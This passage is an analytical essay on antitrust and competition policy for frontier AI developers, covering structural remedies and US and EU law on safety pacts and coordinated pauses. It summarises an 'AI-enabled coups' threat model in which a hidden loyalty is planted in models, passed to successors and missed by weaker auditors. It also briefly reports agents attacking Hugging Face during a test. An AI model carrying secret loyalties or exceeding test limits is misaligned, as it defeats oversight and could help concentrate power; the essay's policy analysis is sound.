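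Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar explain how this could lead to dictatorship in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs help from soldiers, officials and other workers, many of whom would refuse illegal orders.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do those people's work.
3. A few people could make such AI loyal to themselves, openly or secretly, or could keep far better AI than anyone else has.
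4. They could then seize power without much help from other people.

In the secret version, a developer's chief executive could tell the AI systems that do the company's research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors, and the armed forces could eventually buy a model that had it. Outside auditors might miss the loyalty because their own AI was weaker than the developer's.

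Having several developers of similar ability could make this harder. One company could use its models to audit another's, and a government could buy military AI from more than one supplier. Competition would also push each developer to sell its best models instead of keeping them for its executives.

A sceptic can reject the second step, since Davidson and his co-authors themselves said in April 2025 that the danger depended on AI much more capable than any that existed then. The third step has some experimental support, because researchers have trained models to hide their goals, but the deception was basic and easy to discover.

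More developers also means more executives who might attempt a coup. Traditional coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions, so a single disloyal AI supplier might be enough unless the army limited how much of its force any one supplier's AI could control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a serious risk would remain even with several equally capable companies. Their argument is a good reason to avoid having only one developer, but a weak reason to prefer six to four, since four can already check each other.

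A president who controlled all military AI would also be dangerous, even without owning an AI company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that companies such as the East India Company have captured states or behaved like them, and worries that entrusting AI wholly to either companies or governments will not be safe. A remedy that takes power from a company therefore helps safety only if it does not give the same power to a few officials.

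### Captured regulators and shared faults

A few developers can also gain power over the people who are supposed to supervise them. Regulators need experts who understand frontier models, and many of those experts work for the developers or hope to. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Accenture may do the job well, but it could lose a large contract if it upsets Anthropic.

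FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Amodei replied on X to the general complaint that regulation shields large companies from competition. He thinks rules can restrain the largest companies without burdening their challengers, as a California safety law does by exempting companies below a $500 million threshold.

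Having more developers would not necessarily prevent regulatory capture, because they could lobby together, but they are unlikely to agree about everything. For example, Meta and Anthropic argued in public about whether the industry should slow down, which gave governments two informed opinions to compare.

Depending on one model carries another risk. Suppose each model has a 1 percent chance each year of a serious hidden fault. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 1 percent chance that a fault affects everyone at once. If customers divide evenly among four models with independent faults, a fault in at least one model is almost four times as likely, but the chance that all four have one in the same year is one in 100 million. Real models have similar training data and designs, so the benefit would be smaller.

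Competitors can also find and publicise faults that customers would miss. Roger Alford, a former Justice Department antitrust official, claims more broadly in Bloomberg Law's *AI Antitrust Enforcement Supports Consumers, National Security* (2024) that more competition would make AI safer. He offers no evidence for this, and it is not true of every remedy.

### Separating cloud companies from developers

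Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress from Seattle, has proposed that no company should own both AI infrastructure and AI systems. On December 1, 2026, she said that Amazon would have to give up one or the other (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Her plan also includes federal charters and safety testing.

Structural separation would not increase the number of developers if each company sold its AI business whole, so its effect on racing would depend mostly on funding. A developer that lost a rich parent company would need other investors, who might want revenue sooner. If the rule also covered minority stakes, Anthropic would lose the support of both Amazon and Google.

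Separating cloud companies from AI developers could help oversight. A cloud company can see which customers are using thousands of chips at once, so a government could require it to report unusually large training runs. A cloud company that did not develop models would have no laboratory of its own to protect, and developers would be less afraid that it would use the information to compete with them. Separation would not make the models much harder for criminals to misuse.

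Separation would also reduce companies' political power, because no company could both build a leading model and decide which rivals get computing power. Davidson and his co-authors favour this division, and would even discourage developers from designing their own chips. That last suggestion could backfire, because Google's chips are one of the few alternatives to Nvidia's. Separation would probably help safety if developers could find patient investors, and might harm it if they could not.

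### Banning exclusive deals and blocking acquisitions

A ban on exclusive supply deals would let developers rent computers from several cloud companies, which would weaken each company's control over them without adding a competitor. Some developers might get more computing power and train faster, but the ban would not increase the total number of chips, so one developer could speed up only by outbidding another. Regulators would see about as much as they do now. The main risk is theft of model weights, which a developer using more data centres would have to protect in more places.

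OpenAI's release in 2025 from its exclusive contract with Microsoft is a rough test of this remedy, but too much else changed at the same time to tell whether the release made OpenAI more or less careful.

Blocking acquisitions would preserve companies that can expose a rival's faults and stop the largest firms from gaining more political power. Alford reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent more than $30 billion to acquire at least 30 AI start-ups by late 2024. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash could let dominant companies absorb the rest unless regulators act first.

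A crash is also when blocking a purchase would be most dangerous. A developer that was running out of money and could not sell itself might release a model too early, dismiss the people who guard its weights, or even sell the weights to whoever paid most. Blocking a purchase works best when the target could survive alone. If it could not, regulators may need to let a more careful company buy it.

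A strict ban could also prevent mergers meant to reduce racing between AI developers. OpenAI's charter promises to help a safety-conscious rival that is about to build very advanced AI first, and a merger would be one way to keep that promise.

### Splitting a frontier developer in two

If a court split a developer in two, both halves would start with the same models and know a lot about each other's abilities. This is close to the most dangerous situation in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which developers are tied for the lead and take no precautions. But each half would have less computing power, so both might fall behind a third company, which would have a bigger lead and could be more careful without losing it.

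Splitting the company would also divide its safety researchers, give inspectors another company to visit, and create another copy of the weights that could be stolen. The two companies could eventually check each other's work, but at first their models would share any hidden fault in the original, including a secret loyalty.

Breaking up a company powerful enough to threaten a government could have a large political benefit, but a court might not act in time. The search case against Google is still on appeal after six years. Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, notes that a second federal judge has found that Google illegally monopolized advertising technology, and that neither judge broke the company up. If AI greatly sped up its own development, a developer could gain an overwhelming lead long before a trial. That lead would strengthen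 the case for a breakup but also make it harder for the government to carry one out.

Mandatory testing would make splitting a developer less risky. Amodei proposes that qualified outsiders test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the government be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. Neither half could then get ahead by releasing a model that failed. Either could still take risks during development, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Without mandatory testing, splitting a developer that has a safe lead would probably do more harm than good.

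### Public computing and released weights

Public computing capacity means computers that a government pays for and lets researchers or companies use. Lending them to people who test existing models would improve oversight without creating a new frontier developer. For example, auditors could search more thoroughly for hidden loyalties. But if the government lent them to companies that wanted to train frontier models, it would add competitors to the race.

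A government could also favour research that makes AI useful for reducing risk. The series on an international project includes a proposal to promote abilities such as forecasting while limiting AI's ability to do AI research. But officials would gain power by choosing who got the machines, and would need to stop recipients from using them to build something dangerous. It would be better for an independent body with published rules to make these decisions than a minister.

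When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, and researchers can study it without the developer's permission. But criminals can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot undo the release. Release therefore does the least harm when a model has no dangerous abilities or when defenders have already had time to prepare. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that people who protect critical systems get powerful hacking tools before anyone else, and that nobody share military abilities widely.

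Public release also spreads power less than it may seem. Amodei argues that it mostly shifts power towards whoever has the most chips. His company competes with free models, but the argument has some merit, because a person who downloads a model can run one copy on rented machines, while a large cloud company could run a million.

The effect on racing is unclear. Free models reduce what a developer can earn from a short lead, so it has less reason to rush, but they also help trailing companies catch up.

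Davidson and Hadshar suggest a narrower rule under which the leading developer would have to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective computing used for its best one. Effective computing counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. The other developers would be about a year behind if the leader's effective computing grew tenfold every year, and about a month behind if AI research sped up so much that it grew tenfold every month. The rule would limit the leader's advantage even when progress was very fast. It would keep the weights from the general public, but every buyer would have to guard them well.

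### The remedies compared

Banning exclusive deals and paying for computers to test models look like the safest choices, because their effect on safety doesn't depend on whether an extra competitor would make developers more careful. The effect of splitting up a developer depends on this most. No government has tried these remedies on frontier developers and measured the effect on safety, so the table marks most rows as reasoning.

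| Remedy | Racing | Oversight | Misuse | Political power | What the answer turns on | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cloud from models | Little change, or worse if developers need quick revenue | Better | Little change | Less concentrated | Whether developers find patient investors | Reasoning |
| Ban exclusive supply deals | Little change | Little change | Slightly worse | Suppliers lose some | Whether every cloud company protects the weights | Reasoning |
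| Block acquisitions of rivals | Worse if the target is desperate | Better | Worse if the target neglects security | Less concentrated | Whether the target can survive alone | Reasoning |
| Split a developer in two | Probably worse | More critics, but more to inspect | Worse | Less concentrated, if it happens in time | Whether the law requires safety tests | Race models; mixed evidence from other industries |
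| Public computing | Little change if for testing; worse if for frontier training | Better if for testing | Depends on who gets access | Companies lose some; officials gain some | What the government lends the machines for | Reasoning |
| Release weights | Unclear | Easier to study, but impossible to recall | Worse for dangerous models | Slightly less concentrated | What the model can do and who has the chips | Reasoning |

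## When safety cooperation becomes an illegal restraint in the United States

Rival developers of any size or ownership can also try to reduce AI risks by cooperating. American antitrust law mostly permits this if each developer still decides for itself what to release and when. The legal risk grows as developers learn more about each other's plans, and it is greatest when they agree to delay releases.

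### Pausing alone

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 carried little antitrust risk, even if they kept better products from customers. Its rivals could have noticed and paused too without making an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint against telephone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories. The complaint described companies acting alike but gave no good reason to think they had agreed to do so.

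A developer can still face antitrust enforcement over the way it announces a pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". A promise to stop if competitors stop looks a little like an offer to them. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had told investors that the company would end a price war if its only rival did the same. The FTC called this an invitation to collude, which can violate section 5 of the FTC Act even if nobody accepts. The agency would have a harder case against Anthropic, because Anthropic was writing about a public danger and planned to discuss the idea with policymakers. But a cautious developer would announce plans that don't depend on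 what its competitors do.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI, and to assist it instead. Felstead thinks the promise to stop competing would be a unilateral decision if it stood alone. But OpenAI would work out the terms of its assistance "in case-by-case agreements", and the other company would have to accept the help. Carrying out the promise could therefore create an agreement to restrict output. This may never happen, because the charter does not define which projects qualify or when one is close enough to building AGI.

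Developers may also lobby together. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors have been free to jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Three developers could ask Congress to make them all pause, but they could not legally agree to pause while they waited.

### Sharing vulnerabilities and incidents

Antitrust lawyers worry about information exchange because competitors who know each other's plans may stop competing without agreeing to. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that such exchanges are not illegal per se and can make a market more competitive. Courts consider how the industry is organised and what the companies exchange. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that compared salaries, an appeals court asked how current and specific the information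 was and whether the public could see it.

If one developer warns another that a certain string of text switches off its model's safeguards, and that the other's model may have the same weakness, a court would probably see no harm. But if the developer adds that its next model has failed a hacking test and will not be ready before June, the rival learns that it need not hurry until then. Both statements concern safety, but the second is current, specific and secret, and the developers sell in a market with few large firms, where courts are most suspicious. Developers can usually leave release dates out of the incident reports they share.

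Six companies already share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum also runs a fund for independent safety research. It announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 but, as Felstead notes, has published very few details of how the sharing works. An organisation like this can lower the antitrust risk by removing names and dates from a report before passing it on. But using an intermediary does not by itself protect the members, because an agreement that competitors make through a trade association is still an agreement between competitors.

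Anthropic's Project Glasswing raises a different question because it gives its members access to a model that other companies cannot get. Members use the model, Mythos, to look for security weaknesses in critical infrastructure. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, they share sensitive technical information and received exclusive access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as far more capable than any publicly available system. In April 2026, an analysis in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argued that the project might violate section 1. It added that AI companies had previously exaggerated security risks to justify limiting access to their models.

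The most relevant law concerns group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of office-supply retailers had expelled one of its members. The Supreme Court refused to treat the expulsion as illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed to compete. A cybersecurity company outside Glasswing might argue that it needed Mythos to compete with the members. But a company may normally choose its own customers, so the claim looks weak if Anthropic picked the members by itself. It would be much stronger if members had asked Anthropic to turn away their competitors, or if the restrictions had lasted long after software makers fixed the weaknesses.

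### Testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already released, so neither learned much about the other's plans. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of antitrust enforcement. If so, antitrust law discouraged tests that could have found dangers before they reached customers.

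A company that tests a competitor's unreleased model learns how good the next product will be and roughly when it will arrive. It may then rush its own model if the competitor's is better than expected, or cancel a price cut if it is worse. An independent tester can prevent most of this by telling the company only about faults that the company's own models may share. The US Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute has played a similar role. By aicentral's count, it has completed more than 40 evaluations of leading models, many of them before release.

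Courts would probably judge joint testing under the rule of reason, since two companies with different skills can build a better test than either could alone. They would probably treat sharing computers to run safety tests the same way. That could change if the companies also used the arrangement to limit how much computing power each used for its products.

### Common thresholds and standards

A shared standard might require extra safeguards for any model that can break into more than a set share of test computers. Courts usually judge standards under the rule of reason because standards help customers compare products, but the companies that write a standard can also use it against a rival.

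In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society itself liable under antitrust law for a letter interpreting its boiler safety code. Hydrolevel had developed a new device for shutting off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its main competitor sat on the committee that interpreted the code. He helped to obtain the letter, which suggested that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe, and the competitor's salesmen showed it to customers. An AI standards body would have similar conflicts of interest, because the developers who understand AI tests best also sell the models that must pass them.

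The legal risk is greater if failing the standard means losing an essential supply. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the maker of a gas burner that lacked a trade association's seal of approval claimed that the association's tests were not objective, that competitors influenced them, and that gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court ruled that this conduct, if proved, was illegal per se. Cloud companies would run a similar risk if they agreed with leading developers not to rent computers to anyone who failed a shared test. They would reduce that risk by publishing the test, applying it to everyone, and letting a company appeal to someone who does not compete with it.

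A safety standard can also become an output restriction. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei's plan might require developers to get certain safety certifications before continuing with a model that has a dangerous ability, or might have them limit how much computing they use for training and how far they let AI improve AI. A cap on computing would be harder to defend than a certification rule, which a company could meet by making its model safer, because the cap would restrict even a company whose models were perfectly safe.

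Agreements about price are still more likely to be illegal. Felstead describes two developers who promise not to undercut each other so that both can afford safety research. A court would probably hold this illegal per se, however they spent the money. It would probably also hold it illegal per se for one developer to agree to sell only to hospitals and the other only to banks so that each could specialise in one kind of risk.

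On September 29, 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Its promises concern how a company supervises itself, so they carry little antitrust risk unless the companies use the accord to agree on release dates or exclude a competitor.

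The president's signature would not make such a side agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials knew what they were doing. The Supreme Court ruled that the companies had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the scheme. Even an agreement with a government can lead to an investigation, as it did in 2019, when the Justice Department looked into four carmakers that had accepted California's stricter emissions limits. It dropped the investigation early in 2020.

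### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out the best-known plan for a joint pause in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps, as Felstead summarises them:

1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, stops work on similar models and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and also stop work on similar models.
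4. Researchers study the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The plan comes in four versions. In the voluntary one, developers make no commitments and face only public pressure to comply. Each developer makes its own decision, so the legal risk is low. But a request without a commitment may achieve very little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

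In another version, a law requires developers to stop. A developer that obeys it has not conspired with anyone, and the same could be true of one that obeys a court order. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a California court for such an order, which would stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

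In a third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and the developers sign nothing with each other. The auditor tests all their models, and each developer promises to stop certain work if the auditor reports that its own model, or another company's, has failed. Using separate contracts may not protect the developers much from antitrust liability. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a retailer made separate deals with toy makers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Each toy maker agreed on condition that the others did too, and the appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that they had effectively agreed with one another. An AI developer that accepts the auditor's terms only because its rivals have accepted them is in much the same position.

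Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests could still give the developers a respectable argument for the rule of reason. Nobody could trigger a pause just because sales were slow, and developers would not have to show each other their unreleased models. But when one company's model failed, another company's model would still come off the market.

The remaining version, a formal contract between the developers, carries the most legal risk. In it, they agree to have their models tested, tell each other about failures and stop work until the models are safe enough.

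### Why a pause that works is also evidence

Felstead points out that the features a pause needs to succeed also prove an agreement. A commitment stops a developer from changing its mind when a rival falls behind, but it is also the "contract" that section 1 requires. When one developer gives notice, the others learn when to stop, but they also get confidential news about a competitor's next product. Inspections confirm that nobody is secretly training a model, but they are also evidence that the companies were watching each other's output. If a contract imposes a $1 billion penalty for releasing early, a plaintiff can argue that the developers expected to make money by competing and agreed not to.

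Ordinary cartels need the same things. Cement companies that want to raise prices must agree on a sales limit, detect cheating and punish it, or each company will secretly sell more. A court cannot distinguish the safety pact from the cement cartel by these features, so the developers would have to rely on their reasons for the pact. If they removed the limit, monitoring and punishment, nobody would have much reason to trust the pause.

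The main precedent on output restrictions is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs college sports, had limited how often each college could show its football games on television. The Supreme Court said that agreements between competitors to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason to the NCAA because colleges cannot play football without agreeing on some things, such as the size of the field and the number of players. The NCAA still lost because its plan raised prices and reduced the number of televised games, and the colleges did not need the plan to play football.

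AI developers would have trouble getting the rule-of-reason review that the NCAA got. Colleges need each other to produce a game, whereas OpenAI and Google each produce models alone. The developers' best reply is that courts have too little experience with joint safety pauses to condemn them per se. A judge might accept this for a pause that begins after a failed test and ends after a repair. A simple promise to build less powerful models for a year would look more like the agreements between competitors that courts already condemn per se.

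### Whether safety is a defence

An agreement that escapes the per se rule can still be illegal under the rule of reason. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The developers must then show that it also benefits competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. The second step is difficult for the developers because safety may not count as a benefit to competition.

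*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the most unfavorable precedent for AI developers that want to coordinate on safety. The society's code of ethics forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work that might make buildings dangerous. The argument that competition makes AI developers neglect safety is very similar. The Supreme Court called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for quality as well as price, and a court could not reconsider that decision for one profession.

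Later cases support the same conclusion. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants refused new cases until Washington, D.C. paid them more. They argued that better pay would mean better representation, but they lost under the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a unanimous Supreme Court said it had regularly refused to accept important social aims as an excuse for restraints.

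*California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999) is more encouraging for developers. A dentists' association restricted how its members advertised prices and quality. The Supreme Court voted five to four to send the case back for closer analysis, because patients cannot easily judge dental work and the restrictions might have protected them from misleading claims. AI customers also struggle to judge how safe a model is. But the case supports rules about what developers may claim, and perhaps a shared test, more than an agreement to keep a model off the market, because developers can give customers the information they need without a joint pause.

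The engineers' ban also applied to every project, while a pause could be limited to models with a particular dangerous ability. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause of this kind, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. That may persuade a judge that a pause is wise, but the Court told the engineers to address competition, and harm to outsiders is not a matter of competition.

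### The first lawsuit over a slowdown

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business and Google in a California federal court on September 18, 2026. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, making paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide, and ask for triple damages and an order to end the agreement. A judge has refused to separate SpaceX from the suit.

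The complaint is unusual because it relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The proposal was Amodei's essay. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to a joint statement in July about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

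Public statements can be enough for a court to infer an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The Supreme Court let the trial judge infer an agreement because each distributor knew that the others had received the invitation and then went along with it. The AI plaintiffs can argue that Amodei's essay was a similar invitation.

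But the distributors adopted specific terms. Amodei's rivals praised a general idea, and their public statements don't make clear which model each had to delay or for how long. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Altman said OpenAI would begin "the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption. That could mean stronger testing as easily as a slower release. OpenAI's pauses also had an obvious explanation in its own agents' behaviour. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work is more useful to the plaintiffs, because it suggests private talks whose contents they could demand to see.

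The plaintiffs also argue that the companies must have known they were coordinating, since they asked for an exemption and then went ahead. This argument is weaker, because a company might ask when it is unsure whether a plan is legal, and then go ahead with only the parts it thinks are lawful. The plaintiffs do not claim that the danger is fake. They accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports, but object to private companies making the rules themselves.

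SpaceX also tried to move the dispute to private arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed the move in October (Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By late November 2026 no court had ruled on whether AI developers may agree to slow down for safety. Defending such an agreement could be expensive even for companies that win. A federal investigation could last for years, require millions of pages of documents and involve the devices of several hundred employees, according to Clubic, a French technology site.

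### Could a pause increase output?

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thinks the law is more favorable to developers than this. According to Clubic, he wrote on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them.

A hypothetical example illustrates his claim about output. Suppose the developers together sell $10 billion of AI services a month, and a three-month pause costs them a tenth of their sales over that period, or $3 billion. A disaster would shut the whole industry for two years, costing it $240 billion in sales. If the pause makes the disaster 2 percentage points less likely, it saves $4.8 billion on average and total output rises, but if the reduction is only 1 point, it saves $2.4 billion and total output falls.

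The logic is sound, but nobody can measure whether the right figure is 1 or 2. A court would have to accept an estimate from the companies that benefit from it, and a judge who applied the per se rule would not consider the estimate. Most of the damage from a catastrophe would also fall outside the market for AI. If a model shut down hospitals, the loss to patients would be the best reason for a pause, but it would not reduce the output of AI models. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), a merger case, that benefits in one market could not justify harm to competition in another. Courts have not settled how far this applies to agreements.

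The ancillary restraints doctrine allows competitors to limit competition a little to make a larger, lawful project work. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City* (1985), two retailers agreed to share a building, and each promised not to sell the other's main products there. Without the promise, one retailer might have paid to attract customers only for the other to take them. The appeals court judged the promise under the rule of reason because the promise helped create a new store.

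For developers, the larger project might be a programme that uses their new models to find weaknesses in widely used software and helps its makers repair them. A promise not to release those models until the makers have had 30 days to respond could be ancillary to that programme. In 2017, competing chip and software companies set a partial precedent when they kept the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in computer processors secret for months while they prepared repairs. But they delayed only an announcement and kept selling their products. If developers agree only to pause, the pause serves no larger project. Lawrence may therefore be right about some agreements, but preventing a catastrophe is too broad a purpose to make every pause ancillary.

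John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge told Clubic that developers had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, because antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He said they could have talked about developing safety protocols together, with slower releases only as a consequence. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes a collective promise to slow development from a joint investment in safety research in which each company sets its own timetable.

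This is good advice if the developers actually change the agreement. Under a real protocol, a model that passes every test on the first day can go on sale the next. If the developers all hold their models back for exactly three months, a judge will suspect that the protocol is a pause under another name. Internal emails would also matter, as would the essays and posts in which the developers have already called for a slower pace.

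### Agreeing to be less safe

Safety cooperation can also break the law when competitors agree not to make their products safer. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, filed in January 1969, the Justice Department accused the association and the four largest American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to delay equipment that reduced air pollution.

The companies had presented their work on smog as a cooperative programme, parts of which sound like proposals for AI today. They shared research and let each other use their patents on pollution controls for free. But the department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete over the equipment and to install it only on dates that suited them all. Such an agreement would have meant that no company had to fear a rival advertising a cleaner car. The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, and promised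 not to restrain each other's decisions about when to install the equipment.

Farmers sued under antitrust law over smog damage to their crops, but in 1973 a federal appeals court held that they were too far removed from the market for pollution controls to recover. Similarly, if AI developers secretly agreed to leave out a safeguard, their customers could sue over receiving a worse product, but a company that criminals used the AI to attack might not be able to.

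Roger Alford warns that AI developers could face a similar charge if they agreed not to deploy safety measures, according to Clubic. The European Commission has fined carmakers for a later agreement about emissions technology. An agreement between AI developers could sound harmless. For example, they might agree that none of them will release a new monitoring tool until all have had time to copy it, so that customers do not think the models without it are dangerous. They might also agree not to advertise stronger safeguards than a minimum standard requires, which would turn the minimum into a maximum. Developers can avoid most of this risk by making every joint standard a minimum and leaving each company free to exceed it without waiting for the others.

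### One slowdown in three designs

Consider again the three developers whose new models may be able to break into computer systems. Developer A's model is ready on January 1, 2027, B's on February 1 and C's on February 15. A test shows that A's model is dangerous, and software makers need until March 2 to repair the weaknesses it exploits. The models of B and C pass. The developers could arrange their slowdown in at least three ways:

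| Design | A waits | B waits | C waits | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause: nobody releases before April 1 | 90 days | 59 days | 45 days | Probably illegal per se |
| Shared auditor: one failure stops all three | 60 days | 29 days | 15 days | Disputed; some chance under the rule of reason |
| Shared test: each developer decides what to do about the result | 60 days | None | None | Rule of reason; probably lawful |

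The fixed pause harms customers the most and has the least to do with the danger. It lasts a month longer than the repairs and stops two models that passed. The developers might say they chose April 1 to be safe, but a plaintiff would say they chose it so that nobody would be first. Even if a judge applied the rule of reason, the developers would probably lose, because the other two designs are less restrictive.

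Having the shared auditor end the pause when the repairs are finished is an improvement, but the developers still have to explain why B and C should wait at all. They could argue that models with similar training probably have similar abilities and that the test may have missed something. That argument supports a second test better than it supports 29 days off the market. The developers would have a much better case if B and C had to stop only when a second test found the same ability.

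With the shared test, the developers agree only on how to measure the danger. A decides to wait, and B and C go ahead. The arrangement would become legally risky if the three also met to discuss release dates, or if B and C's models passed the test and they held them back only because A was waiting. A is also at a disadvantage because B can take its customers for 29 days, and the agreement doesn't stop A from giving up the wait in early February.

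## How European competition law treats safety agreements

The three developers would also have to obey European law if their slowdown affected customers in the EU, even if all three were American and made the agreement in California. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, expect the European Commission to have jurisdiction over most agreements between large AI companies, because they sell worldwide and have European subsidiaries. The Commission can order companies to end an illegal agreement and fine each of them up to 10 percent of its annual worldwide revenue.

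In a case under Article 101, the Commission must first show that the companies made an agreement that restricts competition. The companies can then try to show that the agreement's benefits meet four conditions.

### What counts as an agreement

Companies have an agreement if at least two of them share an intention to act in a certain way, even if the agreement is unwritten and not binding. Gentlemen's agreements and simple understandings therefore count. An agreement can be illegal even if nobody carries it out.

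A concerted practice requires even less. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), five Dutch mobile operators met once and discussed cutting the commission they paid to dealers. The EU's Court of Justice held that one meeting can be enough, and that courts should presume that companies that stay in the market use what they learn from each other. If the three developers met once to compare release dates, each would have to prove that it had ignored the information.

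Public statements are risky too. Hua and Belfield cite a case in which the Commission suspected container shipping lines of coordinating by announcing future price increases, although the lines had not been in secret contact. The lines ended the case in 2016 by promising to change their announcements. Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies are a little like those announcements, but they gave no dates. As in the United States, a company may still decide by itself to follow a competitor's pause.

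### Restriction by object and by effect

Some agreements restrict competition "by object", which means they are harmful enough by nature that the Commission does not have to prove their effects. Examples include fixing prices, limiting output and paying a competitor to delay a product. For any other agreement, the Commission must prove a restriction "by effect", which requires comparing the market with how it would have been without the agreement.

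An agreement can restrict competition by object even if its motive is good. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), Ireland's main beef processors planned to cut the industry's capacity by 25 percent. Some would close their plants, and the rest would pay them to do so. The companies said they wanted to rescue an industry with far too many plants, but the Court held that the plan restricted competition by object. AI developers would have a better motive for a joint pause, but they would use similar means.

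A restriction by object resembles per se illegality in the United States, except that European companies may still try to justify it under Article 101(3), which Hua and Belfield warn is difficult. Of the three slowdown designs, the fixed pause until April 1 would probably be a restriction by object. The shared test would probably not be, because each developer would still decide when to release its model. The shared auditor is harder to classify, because one failed test would stop all three companies.

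### Four conditions for an exemption

The developers would have to prove that their agreement meets all four conditions of Article 101(3).

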